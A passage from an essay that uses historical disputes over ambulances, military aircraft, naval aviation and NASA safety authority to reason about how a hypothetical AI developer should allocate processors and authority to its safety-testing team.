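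Letterman's report contains a better comparison. A few of the Army of the Potomac's ambulances reached Pope's battlefields in late August and worked alongside ambulances from corps without the new system. Letterman had heard that the contrast was "very striking" in favor of his own. Both groups faced the same enemy and the same retreat, which removes several of the objections to comparing Second Bull Run with Antietam. But the comparison involved only a few ambulances, Letterman heard about it secondhand, and he was judging his own reform.

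Fredericksburg gives some evidence about how much holding the field mattered. The Union lost badly, but its ambulance crews brought in most of the wounded they could reach during the night. Men who had fallen close to the Confederate line lay there much longer because enemy fire kept the crews away. By then Letterman had also reorganized the army's medical supplies and field hospitals, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the ambulances.

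### Meigs's objections and the Act of 1864

In August 1862 Hammond had asked for an ambulance corps for all the Union armies, but Henry Halleck, the general in chief, turned him down. After Second Bull Run the idea gained supporters outside the Army, among them Henry Bowditch, a Boston physician who published a four-page pamphlet, *Abuse of army ambulances*. Meigs's letter to Bowditch is a good statement of the case for leaving shared transport with the people who run it.

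Meigs thought one transport department was cheaper and simpler than several. If doctors bought their own wagons, horses and hay, he argued, the artillery, cavalry and chaplains would have equal reason to do so. He also doubted that surgeons, already overburdened after a battle, would be better at business than officers trained for it. He pointed out that a board of five medical officers had chosen the Army's ambulance designs before the war, and said that most of the vehicles built to them had broken down and been abandoned.

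Meigs also pointed to what a large department could do at short notice. On the last afternoon of Second Bull Run, the secretary of war, who believed that Pope had won, asked him to send help. His staff had fitted out 250 ambulances by six o'clock, and by the end of the night they had sent 450 vehicles, nearly 2,000 horses and mules, and more than 1,000 drivers and attendants. A medical service with only its own ambulances could not have done this. But most of the ambulances were new, many of the horses were unbroken, and a few of the drivers got drunk or ran away. The train set off with empty water kegs because the new wood leaked and filling 500 of them would have taken hours. Letterman's drills and daily inspections were meant to provide the hundreds of trained crews that Meigs could not find overnight.

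Some of Meigs's objections do not apply to Letterman's order, which left the buying to quartermasters and kept surgeons away from the horses. His objection about idle men is harder to answer. He asked whether an ambulance corps would stay in the rear tending the wounded while the army was losing at the front. He preferred the regimental bands, which the Army had recently abolished. Bandsmen had carried the wounded during battles and played music the rest of the time, so they were useful between battles too. A safety team with idle processors faces the same complaint about idleness.

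The House of Representatives passed an ambulance bill in February 1863, but it did not become law. That March, Bowditch's son, a cavalry officer, died after lying wounded on a battlefield without an ambulance to collect him, and Bowditch campaigned harder. By then several other Union armies had copied Letterman's system.

Congress finally extended the ambulance system to all the Union armies in an Act of March 11, 1864. The Military Division of West Mississippi's *General Orders No. 38* republished the full text that August for troops in the South. The Act gave the medical director of each army corps "direction and supervision" of its ambulances, animals and crews. A board of medical officers examined the men whom commanders chose for the work and could reject them, a safeguard the 1862 order had lacked. An officer who used an ambulance for an unauthorized purpose received a public reprimand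 for the first offense and dismissal from the service for the second.

The Act left two important powers outside medical command. Ambulance officers still drew their supplies from the quartermasters' depots, and the captain, the medical director and the commander of the army corps had to approve each request. The Act's last section also preserved the "rightful authority" of commanders over their medical staff, so a general could still leave an ambulance behind, although he could no longer load it with baggage.

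This happened within months, in August 1864, when part of the Army of the Potomac crossed the James River to fight during the siege of Petersburg. Thomas McParlin, Letterman's successor, reported that "military considerations" made it proper to take only ten ambulances for each division, while the rest stayed parked. Under the Act, a division with ten regiments of 300 men was entitled to 20. The general may well have been right, because a long train of wagons can slow an army. But a rule against misusing a resource does not guarantee that its intended users will have it when they need it.

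### Kelly's helicopters in Vietnam

A century later, American officers had much the same argument about helicopters. The 57th Medical Detachment arrived in South Vietnam in 1962 with five air ambulances. Late that year its superiors took scarce engine parts from it to use in helicopters that carried troops into battle. The detachment could not fly for several weeks, though its assigned purpose had not changed.

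Major Charles Kelly took over the detachment in January 1964. It answered to the Army's support command in Vietnam, which was led by Brigadier General Joseph Stilwell Jr. and also ran ordinary transport helicopters. The command wanted the red crosses on Kelly's aircraft to be removable, so that crews could carry passengers or cargo when there were no wounded to collect.

The commanders had good reasons for wanting this. American forces in Vietnam were still small, helicopters were scarce, and an air ambulance waiting on the ground was no help to an outpost short of ammunition. Flexibility could also help patients. Transport crews already picked up wounded soldiers when they were nearby, and if every helicopter could do either job, the nearest one could answer a call.

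Kelly answered that an ambulance needs to be ready before anyone calls. A helicopter halfway through a cargo flight has to land and unload first, and it may not have a medic on board. His crews practiced night pickups and landings under fire, which a transport pilot might try only occasionally. The laws of war are also supposed to protect aircraft that carry the red cross and do only medical work. Repeatedly adding and removing the cross would weaken that protection, which was already limited in Vietnam because enemy soldiers often fired at marked helicopters.

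A large fleet can share its aircraft much more safely than a small one, and Kelly's fleet was small. Suppose each of five helicopters is away on other work half the time, independently of the rest. The chance that none is free when a call comes is about 3% (0.5⁵). If repairs leave only two in service, it rises to 25%. In practice the risk is higher in both cases, because heavy fighting increases the demand for ammunition, troops and ambulances at the same time.

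Kelly resisted partly by flying more. He moved some of his aircraft into the Mekong Delta and flew regular night circuits in search of patients, which made it harder to claim that his helicopters were underused. These flights helped patients, but they also show how the threat of losing a resource can push people to keep it visibly busy.

On July 1, 1964, Kelly landed under fire to collect wounded soldiers. When the adviser on the ground told him to leave, he replied, by most accounts, "When I have your wounded", though *FIVE WORDS*, an essay on leadership in the air ambulance units, records a slightly different version. A bullet killed him moments later. The Army kept its dedicated air ambulances and gave up on the removable crosses. Kelly's death probably influenced that outcome more than any evidence did, because nobody had compared how many patients each arrangement would save.

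The Army later placed most of its air ambulances in Vietnam under a medical headquarters, the 44th Medical Brigade. When Communist forces launched the Tet offensive in early 1968, the brigade constantly tracked which aircraft could fly so that it could move them to the detachment in greatest need, according to *From Tet To Stand-Down*, a chapter of the Army's history of these units. Only seven of one company's 25 helicopters could fly. The brigade could use its aircraft flexibly, as Stilwell's command had wanted to, without taking any from medical work.

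Medical command did not satisfy everyone, though. Another chapter, *The Pilot At Work*, describes how the commander of the 4th Infantry Division complained about his air ambulance support in 1967. The division fought in the highlands, where the thin air reduced the weight a helicopter could lift. Changing who commanded the helicopters could not fix that, and medical command meant that he had to ask somebody else for help when his men were wounded.

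### The one-hour rule in Afghanistan

On June 15, 2009, Robert Gates, the US secretary of defense, ordered that helicopters bring critically injured American troops in Afghanistan to a treatment facility within 60 minutes of the call. The goal had been two hours. The new limit matched the "golden hour", an old rule of thumb in emergency medicine that badly injured people do much better if they reach proper care within an hour.

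In *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality of Combat Casualties*, Kotwal, Howard and colleagues (2015) compared the periods before and after the order. They used summary figures for all 21,089 American casualties in Afghanistan between September 2001 and March 2014. They could also match flight records with medical records for 4,542 of those who traveled by helicopter.

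| Measure | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from call to treatment facility | 90 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Missions completed within 60 minutes | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Killed in action (died before reaching a treatment facility) | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| Died of wounds after reaching one | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Deaths among all casualties | 13.7% | 7.6% |

The first two rows come from the matched records and the other three from the full population. The percentages for killed in action and died of wounds leave out people with minor injuries who returned to duty within three days.

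The order very probably caused much of the large drop in transport times, but the number of lives it saved is harder to estimate. Deaths had been falling before June 2009, so Kotwal and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the order. If that trend had continued, 10.3% of all casualties in the war would have died by the end of the study, compared with the actual 8.6%. Multiplying the difference of 1.7 percentage points by 21,089 casualties gives their estimate of 359 lives saved.

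That estimate depends on a straight-line trend continuing for almost five more years. The researchers' 95% range for the prediction is 8.7% to 11.9%, which corresponds to about 20 to 700 lives. At the same time, medics on the helicopters received better training, blood transfusions became more common and the military placed more surgical teams near the fighting. Explosions also caused a growing share of injuries, which made the wounds worse and may have hidden some of the benefit.

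The matched records give weaker support. They cover only 37% of the casualties who qualified for that part of the study, and they underrepresent deaths before treatment, particularly from the years before the order. Overall mortality in this group barely changed, from 9.8% before the order to 10.1% after it. Among the most severely injured, 25.7% of those who arrived within an hour were killed in action, compared with 30.2% of those who arrived later. The difference is modest, and Kotwal and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow helicopters.

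Other studies suggest that speed helps some patients much more than others. Shackelford, Del Junco and colleagues (2023), in *The Golden Hour of Casualty Care*, estimated that reaching a surgical team within an hour of injury may reduce mortality by 66%. *Impact of prehospital medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) transport time on combat mortality* linked faster transport to better survival among people with both an amputation and a torso injury, but found no such link for those with only an amputation. Robinson, in student research on the military's trauma registry, found lower hospital mortality among casualties who took longer to arrive, probably because some of the worst injured died during the delay and never reached a hospital.

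### Command, aircraft and the clock

Doctors did not command these helicopters. In the years before the order, the Army had moved its air ambulance companies from medical units into aviation brigades, so by 2009 they generally answered to aviation officers. The Air Force helicopters that joined the effort had their own commanders. Kotwal and colleagues do not report who commanded each flight, so their figures don't allow a comparison between medical and aviation command. But transport times fell by half without a transfer to medical command.

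Kotwal and colleagues list several changes that followed from the order. The military simplified the procedures for launching a helicopter and for approving the launch. It also sent more Army helicopters, spread them over more bases and added Air Force helicopters. Before the order, decisions about care outside hospitals were scattered among leaders at every level, who could make them or put them off. Gates outranked all of these leaders and could both demand a result and supply the aircraft to achieve it.

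Gates's order sped up evacuation, but the evidence does not show how much of this came from the time limit and how much from the extra helicopters. Units given a limit but no more aircraft might only have found better excuses for their delays, and the extra helicopters might still have been held for launch approval if there had been no limit. The Army helicopters were also already dedicated ambulances, a role other people had secured long before the order, so Afghanistan does not show that a deadline would have protected patients under the shared use that Stilwell's command wanted.

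A time limit can also distort choices, for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom gave about rewarding what is easy to measure. Crews under pressure to arrive within an hour might fly to a small surgical team nearby instead of a better-equipped hospital farther away. Among the most severely injured, 9.1% of those taken first to a larger combat hospital later died of their wounds, compared with 15.7% of those taken first to a smaller team. After the order, however, the share of patients taken first to the larger hospitals rose from 42% to 48%, which the added aircraft may have made possible.

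Larch could set a similar limit by requiring the infrastructure group to deliver processors within 24 hours of any request to test a model before staff use it, and to report the actual waiting times to the board. This would suit a company that does not want its safety team running machines, and it would expose delays that a quarterly total of processor-days hides. Larch would also need to buy or reserve enough processors to meet the limit in a launch week, which makes the rule similar to a guaranteed share. Like a guaranteed share, it would not let the head of safety stop Monday's handover. The chief executive or the board would have to set the rule, because they can overrule both the head of infrastructure and the head of product, as Gates could overrule the commanders in Afghanistan.

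## Military aircraft under air force command

Gates could set a time limit for air ambulances because they already had only one job, but fighters and bombers have several. The same fighter can guard troops, escort bombers or attack an enemy airfield, and every commander on a long front wants some aircraft overhead. Armed forces can divide their aircraft among ground or naval commanders, which gives each commander something like a guaranteed share, or pool them under an air commander, who has custody of them and sends them where he thinks they will do the most good.

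Suppose three divisions hold a front and their army has 60 fighters. If each division gets 20, an enemy with 40 can outnumber any one division's fighters two to one. An air commander who controls all 60 can outnumber the attackers, provided he hears of the attack in time and his airfields are close enough. If he guesses wrong about where the enemy will attack, one division may see no friendly aircraft.

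Ground commanders often prefer an "umbrella", a standing patrol over their own troops, but this ties up many aircraft. If a fighter can stay over the front for an hour and fly twice a day, keeping four of them over one division for 12 hours takes 48 flights, or 24 aircraft. Three divisions would need 72 aircraft, and each division would still have only four fighters overhead if 20 bombers arrived.

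### Divided aircraft in Tunisia

On November 8, 1942, American and British forces under General Dwight Eisenhower landed in Morocco and Algeria. They pushed east toward Tunisia, where German and Italian troops were arriving. Each landing force had its own aircraft, and the British and American air headquarters planned separately. In an October directive, Eisenhower's staff had warned commanders not to waste aircraft on unimportant targets, but had also allowed a task force commander to assign some of his aircraft to a particular unit.

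During the first drive on Tunis, the British First Army had practical command of the forward aircraft. *The Winter Campaign*, a chapter of the American air forces' official history, describes one result. In early December a senior ground officer ordered an unescorted daylight attack on a German airfield, over the protest of the Royal Air Force (RAF) officer who led the wing. The RAF lost an entire squadron of lightly armed bombers in the attack.

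By January 1943 the American II Corps, under Major General Lloyd Fredendall, had its own supporting air command in central Tunisia. When French troops nearby urgently asked for air reconnaissance, Fredendall ordered the air command to refuse because II Corps had no responsibilities in that area. Rife (1998), in *Kasserine Pass and the Proper Application of Airpower*, adds that aircraft sat idle during a fierce German attack on the French lines.

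On January 31 German dive bombers hit an American truck convoy and caused many casualties, and ground commanders demanded constant air cover. Major General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Allied air forces in the region, told Fredendall that providing it over one small section of the front would use up his aircraft without any lasting effect. Two days later a patrol of ten American fighters met 20 to 30 dive bombers with eight to ten escorts. The Americans lost five aircraft and shot down one. By then the most experienced American fighter group was down to 13 aircraft, and it had to withdraw during the fighting.

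The Germans attacked in force on February 14, drove II Corps back in disorder and broke through Kasserine Pass on February 20, before Allied reinforcements stopped them. Rife, an Air Force officer, thinks the main lesson of the defeat is that the Allies handled their aircraft badly, largely because of poor doctrine.

The battle is weaker evidence for this than the weeks before it. The German advance overran forward airfields, and bad weather kept most aircraft from helping between February 18 and 21. On February 21 and 22, American antiaircraft gunners destroyed five friendly planes. Eisenhower had also begun to centralize air command in January, so it was no longer purely divided when the defeat happened. Rife himself notes that the Army's 1942 manual did not call for attaching air units to ground units, although it gave the supported ground commander the final decision on which targets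 came first.

### The reorganization of February 1943

Allied leaders had approved a new structure at their Casablanca conference in January, and it took effect on February 18, during the German offensive. Under Spaatz, the British air marshal Arthur Coningham took command of all the aircraft that worked with the armies in Tunisia. General Harold Alexander commanded the armies. Coningham had worked in much the same way with General Bernard Montgomery in the Egyptian and Libyan desert, where they had shared a headquarters as equals.

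A division or corps commander who wanted aircraft now had to ask through higher headquarters. The army commander still decided what a campaign was meant to achieve, but Coningham decided which aircraft to use and how. He stopped umbrella patrols unless his own headquarters authorized them, combined the light and medium bombers into a single force, and sent fighters to attack enemy aircraft at or near their bases. Mortensen notes that the air commands supporting the armies had previously been subordinate, which limited their influence over strategy and priorities. When aircraft were divided among ground commanders, each had reason to keep his share for protection and little reason to send it against distant airfields.

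The best evidence for the new system comes from Montgomery's attack on the Mareth Line, a fortified position in southern Tunisia, in late March. The air units that normally supported the other two armies attacked German aircraft and airfields so that Montgomery's air force could concentrate on supporting his troops. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, records 281 bomber flights in three days against two airfields behind the line, both of which the Germans soon abandoned. If each army had owned its aircraft, two generals would have had to lend theirs to help a third.

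The Americans also began to do better in the air. By its own account, their air support command had been losing more aircraft than it shot down, but from March 23 to April 3 it reported destroying 60 and losing 15.

Several other things had changed by then, however. The American units around Kasserine had started with no radar, but by March they had equipment that could direct fighters toward the enemy. In December Major General James Doolittle had estimated that only about a third of his 600 aircraft could operate against the enemy at one time, mainly for lack of airfields close to the front. In March engineers built new airfields, and the fighters returned to the good fields at Thelepte, which the Allies had lost in February. An aircraft carrier had delivered 75 replacement fighters, and some squadrons had a better model of Spitfire. The Germans were also weaker, because by the end of February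 Allied attacks on shipping had forced them to pull fighters back to guard ports and convoys.

Gladman (2009), in *Air Support after the Reorganization of February 1943*, credits the new command structure, but also staff who transferred from the desert and intelligence that was already improving. Pilots also tend to overcount the aircraft they destroy. The figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from central command. Some of the other causes weren't fully separate from central command, because after months of confusion a single authority had begun to decide where engineers should build airfields.

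The new system hurt ground commanders in ways that the totals don't show. On April 1 George Patton, who had replaced Fredendall, complained that German aircraft had bombed all his division command posts and that he had no air cover. Coningham sent back a message questioning the courage of Patton's troops, and their superiors reprimanded both men. Patton had reason to complain, since German attacks on his corps peaked that day with 87 aircraft. Two days later American Spitfires caught about 20 dive bombers and reported shooting down 14 for the loss of one. Coningham's approach was probably working, but Patton's men had been bombed in the meantime.

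Photographs and reconnaissance are a clearer example of neglect. When Omar Bradley took over the corps in mid-April, he told Spaatz that his troops were getting too little of either. Spaatz agreed and found that most reconnaissance flights had been gathering information for the air forces' own use. He asked for a more senior liaison officer to represent the corps.

The air commanders also had reason to hide how useful they could be. On March 26 fighters and bombers attacked German positions near El Hamma at low level for more than two hours, with fresh squadrons arriving every 15 minutes. Ground troops broke through by nightfall. Eleven pilots were missing, and air commanders usually tried to avoid this kind of close support. The official history cites Montgomery's chief of staff, who said that senior RAF officers tended to play down the success because they feared the army would keep asking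 for more.

### Field Manual 100-20

The US Army turned the new arrangement into doctrine on July 21, 1943. The War Department's *Command and Employment of Air Power* (1943), known as Field Manual 100-20, states in capital letters that land power and air power are "co-equal and interdependent forces". The commander of a theater of war was to direct ground forces through a ground commander and air forces through an air commander. He was not to attach air units to ground units unless the ground units were operating independently or were isolated by distance or poor communications.

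The manual favors central command mainly for its flexibility. A central commander can use all the available aircraft against one area and then another, which he can't do if he parcels them out. The manual also rejects the air umbrella as "prohibitively expensive" and possible only over a small area for a short time.

A separate part of the manual ranks the tactical air force's priorities: control of the air first, cutting off the enemy's troops and supplies second, and helping ground forces on their immediate front third. The manual describes attacks close to friendly troops as the hardest to control, the most expensive and generally the least effective, with a considerable risk of hitting those troops.

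This ranking may well have been right on average, but it does not follow from the argument for pooling, because an air commander could control every aircraft and still put close support first. The War Department approved the manual without consulting Army Ground Forces, the command that trained and organized the soldiers who needed that support, which astonished some of that command's officers. Mortensen grants that manuals of this period stated the airmen's views "perhaps too shrilly in retrospect".

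The theater commander still had authority over both services, so a general who thought the air commander was neglecting his troops could appeal to the air commander's superior. In Tunisia, Eisenhower and Alexander were close enough to hear such complaints within days, but British sailors waited much longer for theirs to be heard.

### The Royal Navy's lost air service

In April 1918, after German bombers had raided London, Britain merged the Army's and Navy's air services into the Royal Air Force. The Navy gave up a force that Admiral Sir Roger Keyes later put at 2,800 aircraft and 55,000 men. The Navy had been a leader in naval aviation. Hobbs (2020), in *How the Royal Navy Lost Control of Its Own Air Power*, quotes an American officer who reported in 1918 that any discussion of the subject had to consider British methods.

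For most of the next 20 years the Navy had only partial control even of the aircraft on its own ships. From 1923 the Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, administered the shipborne force that became known as the Fleet Air Arm and supplied 30% of its pilots. The Spectator's *The Fleet Air Arm* (1937) called this "obviously anomalous". But the prime minister told Parliament that the Navy had complete operational and disciplinary control once the aircraft were aboard ship (Hansard, 1936).

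In 1937 a cabinet minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, recommended returning the shipborne aircraft to the Navy, and the government agreed. But according to Hansard's *Fleet Air Arm*, the government left the flying boats and other shore-based aircraft that worked with the Navy entirely under the Air Ministry. The table shows how control changed. "Supply" covers aircraft, crews and training, and "orders" means directing the aircraft on operations.

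| From | Shipborne aircraft: supply | Shipborne aircraft: orders at sea | Shore-based aircraft: supply | Shore-based aircraft: orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 1918 | Navy | Navy | Navy | Navy |
| 1923 | Air Ministry | Navy | Air Ministry | Air Ministry |
| May 1939 | Navy | Navy | Air Ministry | Air Ministry |
| April 1941 | Navy | Navy | Air Ministry | Navy |

The Navy complained mainly about its supply of pilots and aircraft. It could tell a squadron where to fly, but the RAF controlled much of the training, and an ambitious RAF pilot had little reason to build his career on aircraft carriers. Most experienced naval airmen had transferred to the RAF in 1918, so few admirals in the 1930s had flown. The Navy also said its aircraft had fallen behind. It went to war in 1939 with biplane torpedo bombers, while the American and Japanese navies, which had kept their own air services,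 were bringing in faster monoplanes.

Historians broadly agree that the transfer did damage. A U.S. Navy history page says that losing control of naval aviation had serious consequences for Britain in the Second World War. It contrasts this with the American fleet, which learned to operate carriers through exercises and experiments between the wars. Pen & Sword Books' summary of Hobbs's *The Dawn of Carrier Strike* says that the Royal Navy struggled to make the RAF prioritize naval interests and lost ground to Japan and the United States.

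Historians disagree more about how much the RAF was to blame for the decline. Money was short throughout the 1920s and early 1930s, and a separate naval air service would have had to compete with battleships for it. The Navy also made questionable choices, such as asking for two-seat fighters, which were slower, because it thought pilots could not navigate over the sea alone. Naval flying still advanced in these years. In November 1940, 21 of the old biplanes disabled three Italian battleships in Taranto harbor in a single night. The Navy had begun to develop the plan for that attack before it regained control.

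Returning the aircraft did not quickly restore what the Navy had lost. The Navy took full control only on May 24, 1939, a little over three months before the war, and the RAF immediately demanded its aircrew back, according to *On this day 24 May 1939* (2013), a note from the Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association. A user that gets a resource back also has to justify its cost. Winston Churchill, who said he had drafted the compromise for Inskip, was the minister in charge of the Navy by January 1940. In a minute reproduced in Armoured Carriers' *The Fleet Air Arm*, he wrote that he was increasingly worried about how much of Britain's resources the Fleet Air Arm was consuming.

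### Long-range aircraft over the Atlantic

The decision to leave shore-based aircraft with the Air Ministry became far more important in 1942. German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking merchant ships in the middle of the Atlantic, beyond the reach of most aircraft. A U-boat could outrun a convoy on the surface but not underwater, so an aircraft could save ships just by forcing it to dive. The American B-24 Liberator could reach the mid-Atlantic with extra fuel tanks. In the summer of 1942 the RAF's Coastal Command, which patrolled the seas around Britain, had only a handful of these modified aircraft.

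The Navy gained operational control of Coastal Command in April 1941, but the Air Ministry still decided how many aircraft the command got. The air staff believed that bombing Germany was the RAF's most important contribution to winning the war. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, told Churchill in June 1942 that using aircraft for naval purposes was wasteful, and called Coastal Command an obstacle to victory. When the air staff did turn to the U-boats early in 1943, it bombed their bases at Lorient and Saint-Nazaire in France. The raids wrecked both towns but did almost no damage to the submarines, which were sheltered under thick concrete.

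Patrick Blackett, a physicist who led the Navy's operational research (the use of data and statistics to improve military decisions), compared using a long-range aircraft to protect convoys with using it to bomb Berlin. His group used records of how air cover reduced convoy losses to calculate that a Liberator flying from Iceland would save at least half a dozen merchant ships over a service life of about 30 flights. If the same aircraft bombed Berlin, it would drop less than 100 tons of bombs over its life, kill perhaps two dozen people and destroy some houses. Blackett later recalled that the hard part was getting people to believe the figures.

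Blackett's estimate was an average for aircraft protecting convoys in danger. The first few would go to the convoys that needed them most, so the hundredth would save fewer ships than the tenth. He also counted only the direct effects of bombing, but bombing also forced Germany to use guns, fighters and workers to defend its cities. Still, the gap between the benefits of convoy protection and bombing was so wide that his figure for ships could have been several times too high without changing the conclusion, at least for the first few dozen aircraft.

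The argument was weaker for larger transfers. In March 1943 the Navy used similar calculations to request about 190 more heavy aircraft, mainly to hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay on their way to and from French bases. Harris objected, as he usually did, but so did John Slessor, the new head of Coastal Command, who would have received the aircraft. Slessor thought the proposal relied too much on arithmetic. The Navy did not get the aircraft, and its request illustrates that users can overstate their needs too.

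It did get more aircraft for the mid-Atlantic. At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, which also approved Coningham's command, Allied leaders made defeating the U-boats a first claim on their resources and agreed that closing the gap would take about 80 very-long-range aircraft. The number flying from Britain and Iceland rose from fewer than 20 in February to roughly 50 in May. U-boats sank 108 merchant ships worldwide in March, 50 in May and 20 in June. Germany lost 41 U-boats in May, and on May 24 Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes.

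As in Tunisia, other things improved at the same time. Small aircraft carriers began to sail with convoys, groups of warships became free to reinforce convoys under attack, and codebreakers and better radar helped the Allies find U-boats, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the Liberators. But land and carrier aircraft sank a large share of the U-boats lost in May, and convoys with steady air cover lost few ships. The long wait for a few dozen aircraft is hard to defend, given that Bomber Command had hundreds of heavy bombers.

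The RAF was not the only one to blame for the gap in air cover. Some of Coastal Command's Liberators were still waiting for the extra fuel tanks. The US Navy had its own Liberators by early 1943 but used most of them in the Pacific, until President Roosevelt asked in March why so few were covering the Atlantic convoys. The navy had neglected the gap because it gave the Pacific priority, so giving the aircraft to a navy instead of an air force would not by itself have protected the convoys.

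### Pooling and priorities at an AI developer

Larch's infrastructure group already pools processors much as Coningham pooled aircraft, and dividing the processors permanently would waste many of them. But the group's priorities are closer to those of the air staff of 1942, because it puts customers and training runs ahead of safety tests. The head of safety is in the Navy's position, since she can direct the processors she receives but somebody else decides how many she gets.

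Putting her in charge of the whole pool might only change which needs go unmet. For example, she could rank hacking tests first and leave a product team waiting weeks to check a new model for excessive flattery, the fault that made OpenAI roll back GPT-4o. Product staff would then struggle, as Patton and Bradley did, to persuade a specialist that their problem was urgent.

Larch could leave the pool of processors with one group and have the board set its priorities, including a minimum for safety tests. Someone who doesn't work for that group would need to give the board and the head of infrastructure an estimate, like Blackett's, of what each use of the next thousand processors would achieve. The head of safety would also need a quick way to appeal, because Larch's research group wants to hand out its model on Monday. Allied leaders agreed in January to provide aircraft for the Atlantic,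 and most still hadn't arrived in March.

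## NASA's independent engineers and banks' risk officers

NASA's Space Shuttle safety staff were in a much weaker position than the Royal Navy, which could at least argue for its aircraft as a separate service with its own minister. The shuttle program paid for most of the safety work meant to check it. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators wanted engineers outside the program to have the final say on its technical rules. Around that time, many American banks made a similar change by appointing chief risk officers to restrain their lenders and traders. Some of these officers had far more power than others, and researchers have compared how their banks performed.

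### Safety staff who depended on the program

Programs at NASA bought safety work from offices at the agency's field centers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a program's budget affected how much safety work it could buy, and the experts who oversaw the programs depended on them for their livelihoods. The shuttle program manager was responsible for overall shuttle safety but had only one safety staff member.

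Shuttle safety staff had very little technical, managerial or financial independence. The head of shuttle safety at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at the same time. Before each launch, this person organized a safety review for headquarters while also advising the program on safety, and so had to assess work that was partly their own.

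NASA had heard this criticism before. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but gave it no direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on programs and centers for funds. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called for central funding of safety work, but NASA had still not adopted this 13 years later. In 2002 a task force suggested requiring three approvals for each launch, one of them from an independent safety group, so that the group could stop any flight.

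### The foam strike

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team wanted photographs of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided, but shuttle managers refused. The team then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the managers should instead have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

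The engineers resorted to a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the debris that Crater could handle. The people running the model had recently taken over from a more experienced office in California, and nobody asked that office for help. The team's findings took 40 minutes to present to one group of engineers, but the managers in charge of the mission spent only three minutes on the subject when they met.

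Safety staff belonged to both the debris team and the management group but said very little in either. The board blamed their lack of expertise and resources independent of the shuttle program. It said they could either rubber-stamp the program's analysis or challenge it in a meeting where the other side almost always knew more. Larch's head of safety is in a similar position when she has a veto but only a 10% chance of finding out which plan is best.

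Money explains only part of the silence. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and most people at NASA had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Safety staff with their own budget might have believed this too, but they could have paid for a test. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a wing panel, and it made a large hole.

### Engineers who own the rules

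The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. This group of engineers would write the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to grant waivers, or permissions to fly without meeting a standard. It would analyze hazards to the whole shuttle, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

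Waivers mattered because NASA granted so many. It listed 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A waiver can be reasonable when engineers cannot redesign a part, but a program manager who is behind schedule has a strong reason to grant one and little reason to review it later. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the aviation reporter Warwick.

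The power to define an anomaly is easier to overlook. Foam had also come off the tank during a launch in October 2002, but managers chose not to classify it as an anomaly. As a result, it wasn't in the formal problem database, and nobody discussed it at the review before Columbia's launch. An AI developer makes similar decisions when it labels an agent's odd behavior. If Larch's research group can call an alert a routine fault, the head of safety may never have a chance to use her veto.

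The board took two US Navy programs as its main models. SUBSAFE, which the Navy began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, sets requirements for keeping water out and for surfacing in an emergency. A program manager cannot change them without approval from both the technical authority and a separate organization that verifies compliance. Naval Reactors is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from research to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most disputes over a budget or a launch date last.

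Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and the Navy has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. A third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. The board cited failure rates of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The board chose organizations because they had succeeded and did not look for similar ones that had failed. Air Force and commercial rockets also differed in age and design, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the check. The Navy builds many submarines of the same type and operates them for decades, whereas NASA had only a few shuttles and was still learning how they behaved.

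Naval Reactors also provides some support for integration. The engineers who control its technical requirements, not a separate group of inspectors, are responsible for safety, and they understand the reactors because they oversee their design. The board mainly wanted to separate technical decisions from responsibility for cost and schedule. An AI developer could do the same by letting safety staff design training methods alongside researchers, as long as someone else was responsible for the launch date.

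### NASA's arrangement and its revision

The board described what such an organization should be like but offered no detailed design, according to its executive summary as published by Spaceflight Now. As a first step, NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley center in Virginia in 2003. It had its own budget and could investigate a technical problem on request or on its own initiative, without a program's permission, but it could not block a launch. In the terms used for Larch, it had the rights to see and to use, which shuttle safety staff had lacked when they needed an analysis of the foam.

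Its first director had managed the shuttle program's orbiter engineering office during Columbia's last flight. The appointment looked awkward, but few people understand a shuttle without having worked for the program.

The technical authority was operating by 2005. NASA's chief engineer held it and delegated it to senior engineers called warrant holders, each responsible for a system or discipline. They could approve or refuse changes to technical requirements, and headquarters paid for their work. When the shuttle returned to flight that July, its tank again shed a large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. NASA then stopped flying shuttles for almost a year. The new authority had evidently not fixed the foam problem, but it was only a few months old and had inherited the tank's design.

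Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, revised the arrangement in 2006. Authority ran through the agency's regular engineering organization, from the chief engineer to the directors of the field centers and then to their engineers, and safety had a parallel chain. An engineer could work with a project team every day while someone outside the project paid her and heard her objections.

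| Question | Shuttle program before 2003 | Board's proposal | NASA in 2005 | NASA from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
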